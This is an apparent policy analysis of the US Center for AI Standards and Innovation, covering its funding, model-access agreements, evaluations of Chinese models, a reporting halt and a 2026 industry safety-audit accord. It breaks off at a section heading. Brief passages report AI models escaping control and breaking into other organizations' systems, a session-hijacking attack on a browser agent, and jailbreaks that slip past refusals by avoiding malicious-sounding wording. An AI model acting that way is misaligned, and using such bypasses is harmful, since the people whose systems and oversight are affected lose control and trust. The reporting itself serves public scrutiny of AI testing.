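In June 2026, the House Science Committee, which can authorize spending but not appropriate it, voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the Center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the sum was "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly what the Center would need. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but didn't want a higher figure to endanger the bill.

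The bill would authorize $20 million for the Center, less than the $27 million the president had already requested. Appropriators could still provide $27 million, since Congress often gives programs more than their authorized amount. But a member who wanted to hold the Center's budget down could cite $20 million as the level the committee of experts had approved.

Obernolte tried again at a hearing on July 22, telling Kratsios that the Center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported the exchange. Kratsios agreed that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources" but didn't endorse a number. His main concern was hiring, because people who can test frontier models can earn far more in the private sector. He wanted an organization that could bring them in for "tours of duty". Zoe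 Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said at the June meeting that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

Obernolte also mentioned OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The incident is a good argument for more testing, but it doesn't establish whether the right budget is $30 million or $100 million. A $100 million Center would have a bigger budget than NIST's whole cybersecurity and privacy program, which has 199 posts and receives $88 million.

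Appropriators had already tried to get a better answer. The House report for fiscal 2026 asked NIST to describe, within 90 days of the act, the money, staff and capabilities it would need to evaluate Chinese and American models for national security. NIST's response was due in late April. Whether or not it arrived, Obernolte was evidently still unsure two months later.

The Associated Press calculated, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of the British AI Security Institute, which implies that the institute receives roughly $80 million. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so the practical difference may be larger. But the $10 million leaves out the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, which have their own money and test models for some of the same dangers. A fair comparison of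 the two governments would have to include them, and the NSA's budget is classified.

Developers have lobbied for a larger Center, even though it tests their products. In April 2023, before the office existed, Anthropic proposed giving NIST an extra $15 million a year for AI measurement. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to write the institute into law. By August 2026 OpenAI had again urged policymakers to give the Center more money and support, according to ABC News.

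The companies have legitimate reasons to support this funding. Government testers know classified facts about weapons and attacks that a company can't easily learn, and a test by a trusted public body could reassure customers. But a well-funded Center that cannot punish anyone is also the kind of government oversight developers would find easiest to accept, and it could help them argue that states don't need stricter rules of their own. This doesn't make the funding a bad idea, but developers' support for it is weak evidence that the Center would be tough on them.

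The broader lobby also has mixed interests, since people who understand this work well enough to lobby for it often hope to do some of it. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent appropriators a letter from 26 organizations asking for more money for NIST and the Center, without naming an amount. The signers included a software trade association, the business software company Workday, several AI safety groups and Carnegie Mellon University, which had won a $6 million NIST award for an AI measurement center in 2024.

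### What $10 million would buy

A rough calculation gives some sense of these sums. It is only an illustration, since the Center's actual costs could be quite different.

For 2027, NIST requested 34 new posts and $16.05 million, or about $472,000 per post. This is much more than a salary because it also has to cover benefits, equipment, contracts and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 21 posts. NIST's existing AI work costs even more per post, at about $602,000 ($56 million for 93 posts).

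OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, more than the full cost of the person. If the Center's staff used AI as heavily at the same prices, each would cost about $1.07 million a year, including AI.

| Annual budget | Staff at $472,000 each | Staff if each also uses $600,000 of AI |
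|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026 ceiling) | 21 | 9 |
| $20 million (House Science Committee's bill) | 42 | 18 |
| $27 million (president's 2027 request) | 57 | 25 |
| $80 million (roughly the British budget) | 169 | 74 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | 211 | 93 |

The last column could be wrong for several reasons. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and the Center might get discounts or free access from developers. Some of the $472,000 may already be for computing, which would mean counting it twice. On the other hand, evaluators could need more computing than ordinary researchers do. To test whether an AI agent can break into a network, they may have to run it for hours, hundreds of times, and then repeat everything for the next model.

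Even if the true cost of AI use were half as high, $10 million would pay for only about 13 people, a very small group to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and Chinese models while also writing standards. The Center can save money by accepting free computing from the companies it tests, but that makes it more dependent on them. It can also pay outside organizations to do part of the work, or let others pay for it, but both approaches have caused trouble.

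### The 2023 dispute over outside research

In December 2023, six weeks after the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, leaders of the House Science Committee learned that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety research through the institute. The Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and Lofgren objected in a December 14 letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The leaders of two subcommittees, including Obernolte, also signed. The letter did not name a recipient, but press reports identified NIST's likely partner as the RAND Corporation, a large nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government.

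The signers said they supported the institute and NIST's work on AI, but they objected to the procedure because NIST seemed ready to choose recipients without a public competition. A university laboratory with a better idea than RAND's would then have had no chance to present it. Normally an agency publishes a notice of funding opportunity, which explains what it wants to fund and how it will judge applications, and any eligible organization can apply. The lawmakers had seen no such notice and no public explanation of how NIST would pick a partner.

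The lawmakers were also worried about the quality of the research. They thought people in the AI safety field often cited one another without enough criticism from outside experts, and disagreed about basic definitions. Some organizations claimed large benefits for their work without giving evidence, or kept the evidence secret. The lawmakers wanted NIST to hold AI safety research to the same scientific standards as other government-funded research.

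A NIST spokesperson replied publicly that the agency was considering a competitive process for cooperative research and had not decided anything. In February 2024 RAND appeared on the list of more than 200 members of the institute's consortium. NIST set up the consortium through cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and facilities with a partner but can't pay it. NIST does not appear to have announced the kind of award to RAND that the lawmakers feared. The letter may have stopped one, or the plans may never have reached that stage.

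The objection about competition was strong. An institute that wants its measures to be trusted shouldn't begin by choosing its partners privately, especially when its first grants would help determine which research counts as AI safety. But NIST had an excuse for hurrying, since Biden's order gave it 270 days to write its guidelines and a competition can easily take six months or more. Few organizations then had much experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

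The complaint about quality was fair for much of the field, where many papers came out without peer review, but it fits RAND less well. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. The experiment found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Critics accused RAND of exaggerating the danger, but it published this unexciting result.

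### Later awards and earmarks

NIST has since paid outsiders for AI work in several ways. It signed a two-year cooperative agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, for tools to prevent people from misusing AI to design dangerous genetic material. Senate appropriators wrote in their fiscal 2026 report that they were "pleased" with this agreement, which suggests that Congress doesn't object to outside safety research as such.

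The closest parallel with 2023 is an award to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers that MITRE would operate, one to raise manufacturing productivity and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The sum was twice the Center's own annual ceiling. NIST described the award as an expansion of its work with MITRE, which already ran a cybersecurity research center for the agency. That relationship probably let NIST make the award without a new competition.

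NIST was more transparent than it had been in 2023, because it named the recipient, the amount and the purpose. MITRE also has to meet federal rules on independence and conflicts of interest when it runs such centers. But a rival with a good plan for either center seems to have had no more chance to compete than RAND's rivals would have had. The subject may explain why the MITRE award caused less trouble. Factory productivity and cyber defense are familiar purposes with wide support, while in 2023 many members of Congress had only just heard of AI safety.

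Open competition can be slow. In July 2024 NIST invited bids for an institute that would use AI to make manufacturing more resilient, with up to $70 million over five years. Nearly two years later, Gates and Szakal still described the institute as expected "once announced". A similar delay would do more harm in frontier testing, where several generations of models could be released and replaced before the winner had hired anyone.

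Congress doesn't always require competition when it chooses the recipients itself. NIST's 2026 budget included $663 million of earmarks, almost twelve times what the agency had for AI. Members had to disclose who would benefit, which is more openness than NIST offered in December 2023, but no expert panel compared applicants on scientific merit. The Science Committee, whose leaders criticized NIST in the 2023 letter, is separate from the appropriations committees that approve earmarks, but Congress as a whole is the largest source of NIST's uncompeted projects.

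Under the 2027 request, NIST also plans to follow new government-wide guidance that bars outside recipients from using federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The administration presents this as a way to stop taxpayers from paying several times for the same research. It could also give officials an early chance to discourage publication of awkward findings from AI evaluations, although researchers could still publish at their own expense.

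### Private money for researchers and government staff

Philanthropists pay for much of the research that the government doesn't. The largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 the organization invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, four times what the Center gets in a year. In October 2023 four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined several philanthropists in creating a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

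This money has produced tests and methods that government evaluators can use. It also lets a few donors decide which dangers researchers study first. If they fund work on whether AI could help make a biological weapon, for example, that danger will have better tests than discrimination in hiring, even if the public worries more about discrimination. NIST may then adopt the better-developed tests for good technical reasons, and public standards would reflect the donors' priorities without anyone having voted on them.

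RAND was also part of this argument. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that its staff had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. Critics thought a donor's concerns were reaching federal policy through a respected research organization. RAND responds that its purpose is to advise policymakers, and that it discloses its funders and reviews its research independently of them. The government asks RAND for advice on many subjects, so its involvement in the order was not sinister in itself.

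Private money also pays people who work inside the government. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and most members have few staff with technical training. Fellowship programs send experts to congressional offices and agencies for about a year and pay their salaries, which strongly appeals to offices with small budgets. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, has placed many of the fellows who work on AI. In October 2023, Politico found Horizon fellows at several federal departments and on the staff of two congressional committees central to AI policy, including the House Science Committee, which questioned NIST's choice of research partner two months later.

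Critics told Politico that the fellows could steer Congress toward speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also worried about requiring a license to build advanced models. Such a rule might reduce risk, but the largest companies could meet it most easily, and Open Philanthropy had ties to some of them. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

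Horizon replied that it doesn't promote a policy agenda, and that its funders have no part in choosing fellows or deciding where they work. Host offices select and supervise their fellows. House ethics rules bar an office from giving a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organization. People on temporary assignment to federal agencies are generally subject to the same conflict-of-interest laws as regular employees.

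These rules work well against fellows doing specific favors for funders, but they can't do much about selection. A program that recruits people who already worry about catastrophic risk doesn't need to tell them what to think once they arrive. Industry funding could raise the same problem. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed a group of AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It too said that the funders had no say in who became a fellow or where they went.

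The evidence that fellows have changed policy is mostly circumstantial. Reporters have shown who paid them and where they worked, but it is much harder to show that a particular clause would have been different without them. Congress has not passed the licensing system that critics feared in 2023, so if the fellows were trying to bring one in, they haven't succeeded. They may have had more influence over less visible decisions, such as which experts a committee invited to testify or which risks appeared in the first draft of a bill. An office that paid for its own specialists would have less reason to worry about such influence, but Congress would have to fund them.

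## How the government gets access to companies' models

More money would let the Center hire more testers, but the testers would still need access to models. American developers generally keep their best models on their own servers, so the Center negotiates access with one company at a time.

### What the agreements contain

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each as a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that neither was legally binding, so NIST could not have sued OpenAI for leaving out a model.

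On May 5, 2026, the Center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentioned that the Center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST only outlined the new terms and didn't specify their legal form.

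The Center has signed a firmer kind of contract, a cooperative research and development agreement, with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for examining data or a model without getting a copy of it. A 1986 law allows federal laboratories to sign these agreements with outside partners. One with a frontier developer would give both sides clearer obligations, but the public might learn less, because the law lets a laboratory keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

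Developers often give the Center models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, and an attacker who gets around the refusal would get that information. To measure the most dangerous things a model can do, testers need it to respond without refusing.

The Center doesn't always test models with all their safeguards removed. It distinguishes between system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, and model-level safeguards, which developers train into the model. In tests it published in July 2026, the American models ran with the filters off but with their trained refusals intact, so the scores may slightly understate what the models could do.

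Developers can also supply technical help. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had told government testers how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about. Testers with that information can spend a short testing period looking for new problems.

In return, the government offers its classified knowledge. Experts from several agencies can take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the Center convenes. A chemist with a security clearance, for example, can tell whether a model's answer would solve a problem that has held up real weapons programs. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, because officials can't send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers.

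The results go back to the developer as advice. In 2024 NIST planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

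That was an easy case for a voluntary system because the fix was quick and OpenAI clearly wanted to make it. A much harder test would be a fix that meant postponing a major product, and the agreements give the Center no power to require it.

NIST's announcements leave it unclear who decides whether to publish a test result. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so officials have good reason to ask the developer before publishing. The developer can describe the government's tests in its own report on the model and choose which findings to emphasize.

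Developers have less assurance of seeing the results of the classified cyber tests under the June 2026 order. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share an assessment with the company. Under that reading, a developer could hand over a model and never receive the assessment.

### What the Center has published

Judging by NIST's list of its publications, the Center last devoted a report to a single American model in December 2024. It covered OpenAI's o1, which the Center and the British institute had tested before release for skills in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

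The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them, and the best of the other models solved 35 percent, a difference of four challenges. In another set of tasks, o1 had to make a machine-learning model faster or more accurate. It averaged 48 percent and the best comparison model 49 percent, on a scale where 100 percent was the best result people had achieved. Neither institute said whether o1 was safe to release, and the report appeared about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model.

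Since then, American models have appeared in the Center's reports mainly as yardsticks for Chinese ones. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks and combined them with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and assumes that

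P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The Center converts the estimates to a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

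DeepSeek had estimated from its own tests that its model was about two months behind the American frontier, while the Center estimated eight months. The Center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them weren't public, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. The gap between the two estimates is probably the best argument for having a government tester, since a buyer who had read only DeepSeek's report would have overestimated the model.

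CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more detailed. It compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, with three American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. The table shows the scores, in percent, on five of the nine capability tests.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
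|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in open-source software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
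| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

All four models did about equally well on the science questions, which had become too easy to show differences between them. The gaps were much larger on PortBench and the hacking tests. Overall, the Center judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Its cyber skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

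The Center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when testers simply gave it ten exploit-writing tasks, it never refused, in runs of up to 300 turns. Its refusals seemed to depend on whether a request sounded malicious, which a competent attacker would know to avoid. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

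These reports read a little like rankings of countries, with the United States ahead. On ExploitBench, however, a higher score also means a more dangerous model. The most worrying result in the July report came from Mythos Preview, an American model, and the Center has not published a report devoted to it.

### Why open-weight models need no agreement

Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The Center downloaded both models from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. It needed nothing from the Chinese companies, and they couldn't see its questions, limit the number of tests or object to publication.

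Anthropic could do the same thing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 29, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its conclusions should be read carefully, but anyone can download the model and check them.

However, the government gets an open-weight model no earlier than everyone else. Nobody can recall the copies if it finds something alarming, and users can remove the safeguards entirely. The Center also has to pay for the computing and work out the right settings on its own. It reran some of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own tests to check that it had set the models up correctly.

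The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the British institute UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once it had the weights.

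In one test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

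The testers' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less certain because it relied only on ExploitBench. They scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent and GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on that test, but the Center had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent earlier that month, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

### The halt in publishing

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a June Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the Center to stop issuing public reports on what leading models could do. The Journal's story appeared a week after Trump signed the June order. The Kimi K3 results came out after the Center was reportedly told to stop.

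The Center's public record doesn't fit a complete ban. The Center released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17, nine days after finishing the assessment (CAISI, 2026). It published its Kimi K3 results within the following week and an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Officials may have lifted the ban quickly, or it may have applied only to some kinds of report. If it covered only American models, outsiders could hardly have noticed, because the Center hadn't published a separate report on one for 18 months.

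Senate appropriators had instructed NIST to publish regular unclassified assessments of Chinese models, which may help explain why those assessments continued. The appropriators gave no such instruction for American models.

Senator Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about the halt on June 26, though the Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked them to let the Center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd belongs to the president's party, so the complaint wasn't simply partisan.

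On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. The letter requested answers by September 1 on several subjects:

- why the White House had removed two of the Center's directors
- why the Center had taken down documents about its testing agreements
- why it had been unable to publish assessments
- how Commerce would deal with the cyber risks of Chinese open-weight models while the Center had no permanent director
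- whether the Center would still test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship

Khanna was partly right about propaganda. The AI Action Plan directed the Center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and the Center did so in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, but neither does the DeepSeek V4 evaluation from May 1. The Center therefore seems to have dropped this work from its public reports before the reported halt in June.

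In November the White House still didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center, according to the story that ABC News carried.

When results stay inside the executive branch, Congress has trouble doing its part of the work. Members who must decide whether the Center needs $10 million or $100 million can't see what most of its 40-odd evaluations found. They can't tell whether officials treated two companies with similar models alike, or whether a published summary left out the worst result. They also lose the help of outside scientists who could tell them that a test was badly designed.

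Congressional committees can subpoena the information or ask for classified briefings, and the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't give agencies a right to withhold documents from Congress. But a minority member such as Khanna could not issue a subpoena alone, and members who attend a classified briefing can't repeat its contents in a public debate on a bill.

### How voluntary the system is

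On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing system, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, described these events in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3. Commerce cited a national security concern that it didn't disclose at the time. A later explanation was that someone had found a narrow jailbreak.

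The instruction took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models worldwide. It then negotiated privately with Commerce for 18 days. On June 26 Commerce let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining restrictions.

Commerce used its export control powers, which are separate from the June order. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an instruction about foreigners can apply inside a company's own offices. The order's disclaimer does not limit these powers, so it protects developers much less than it might seem to.

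Anthropic could have sued, but the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so the company would have had fewer arguments. A lawsuit would probably also have taken far longer than 18 days, with both models offline in the meantime.

A second case is harder to interpret. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The senators didn't allege that officials had threatened OpenAI. The company may have agreed with the government about the risk, and developers sometimes restrict a model without being asked. Fasano and colleagues describe Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in the spring as the company's own choice, meant to give defenders time to find flaws in important software. Still, OpenAI held its discussions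 while a competitor's models were offline on Commerce's orders, and someone at the company very likely considered that.

The senators clearly suspected that officials were bargaining informally. They asked what legal authority the administration had to request changes to a model "formally or informally", including when it raised the prospect of export controls. They also asked how a company could present evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. In all, they sent nine questions to six officials and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

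In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) described the administration's framework as a secret way to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The June order doesn't give officials the power to decide that. But a company that remembers June 12 might delay a release if an official seemed unhappy, which in practice would work much like a license. This would be worse than a licensing law in one respect, because such a law would normally set out criteria and a right of appeal.

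The unpublished framework might settle part of this argument. Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September, though Marcus thought they revealed very little. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

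Reporting accidents is likewise voluntary, but companies are under pressure to do it. In October NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary steps for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do, and the ninth is to notify the government. The Super Intelligence Force has warned about late notification, so a prudent company will probably treat that step as a requirement.

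### Why companies want one federal tester

Developers have practical reasons to prefer dealing with a single office. Each additional tester needs staff time, a secure connection and perhaps a version of the model without safeguards, which is the version companies least want leaked or stolen. Separate agencies might also want different tests in the last weeks before a release. Lutnick made the Center industry's primary contact in government partly to avoid these problems, but developers with strong cyber models now also have to deal with the NSA.

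A federal agreement could also replace other obligations. In August 2025 OpenAI suggested to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state treat developers as meeting its requirements for frontier models if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center. One set of tests would cost less than a separate set for each of the fifty states. The senators also argue in their letter that customers will hesitate to build on American models if the government can switch them off without warning. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension, though share prices can rise for many reasons.

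Critics doubt that the Center is strong enough for this role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that American testing has little influence on outcomes and that the administration has found the Center easy to sideline. It linked the April firing of the Center's director, Collin Burns, partly to hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. In May Commerce deleted the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

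Burns's removal is also a problem for developers. A company that hands over an unreleased model has to trust that officials will judge it on the evidence, and by the end of June Anthropic had particular reason to question this. A developer that lost that trust could stop sharing models before release, and the Center would have to wait until they were public. Private evaluators working inside the companies might do some of the early testing instead, but they don't have the government's classified knowledge.

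Britain's institute also relies on voluntary access, so voluntary testing can evidently work while both sides want it to. OpenAI's proposal would have been riskier for California, because it would have replaced duties the state can enforce with an agreement that the company or Washington could abandon.

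## Safety auditors hired by the companies they check

The Center tests models mainly around their release, and only when developers cooperate. Under the September accord, six companies promised to have private auditors check the safety controls the companies use throughout a model's training and deployment. The companies will choose the auditors, which makes it hard to know how much to trust a favorable audit.

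### The accord and its deadlines

Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Their absence leaves a large gap in the accord's coverage, because both companies build their own models and rent out the computers that run other developers' models.

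The idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg had talked to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The result is less than 400 words long, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) pointed out. The fullest account of its wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company committed to four "layers":

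- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work
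- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

For example, a company might have a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents. The internal team would try to get around the filter, and the outside auditor would then test it separately. If the auditor succeeded where the internal team had failed, the board committee would hear about it and have to make sure someone improved the filter.

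The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The promise about hacking followed a series of embarrassing accidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

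The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The table is based on the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
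| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check compliance |

The roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

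A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could suggest better standards then, but would later be judging partly its own work. The board committees may also be less independent than they sound. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so any director on its committee serves with his consent.

### What the accord leaves open

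The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter designed to stop 60 percent of dangerous requests would pass if it did so, as would a competitor's filter that was designed to stop 99 percent and did. The two audits might look much the same to a customer. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company will apparently write its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and may eventually produce common ones.

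The agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that signs a contract on December 31 meets the deadline even if the auditor's report arrives after the company has retired the model.

The companies also did not promise to publish the reports, which go to the board committee. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they may learn only that an audit took place.

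The accord also sets no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no way of enforcing the promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but no signatory gets a right to inspect another's models or records.

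The FTC could still sue a company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit, because the agency's power over deceptive practices covers broken public promises. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

### How the conflict of interest works

The conflict of interest begins when the developer chooses its auditor. Suppose two firms bid for the work. One wants to read training records, interview staff and publish what it finds, while the other offers to test only the filters on the finished product, for half the price. The developer may choose the second firm just to save money and trouble. If enough developers do the same, demanding auditors will lose business and other firms will learn to propose less thorough audits.

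The developer and the auditor it hires agree on the scope of the audit, and any danger outside that scope goes unexamined. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads an audit firm, warns that customers may mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the warning is sensible.

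During an audit, the auditor depends on the developer for documents, computing and staff time. If the auditor finds a serious flaw, the developer can dispute it, ask for milder wording or argue that it falls outside the scope. The auditor knows that the contract will soon come up for renewal. The accord has only six signatories, so losing one could deprive an auditor of a sixth of the clients the accord created.

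In a doubtful case, even an honest auditor who wants to keep a client may find the client's explanation a little more convincing than it deserves.

Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same clients, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a national board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors. The September accord includes a board committee, but no ban on selling other services and no inspectors to check the auditors' work.

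### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

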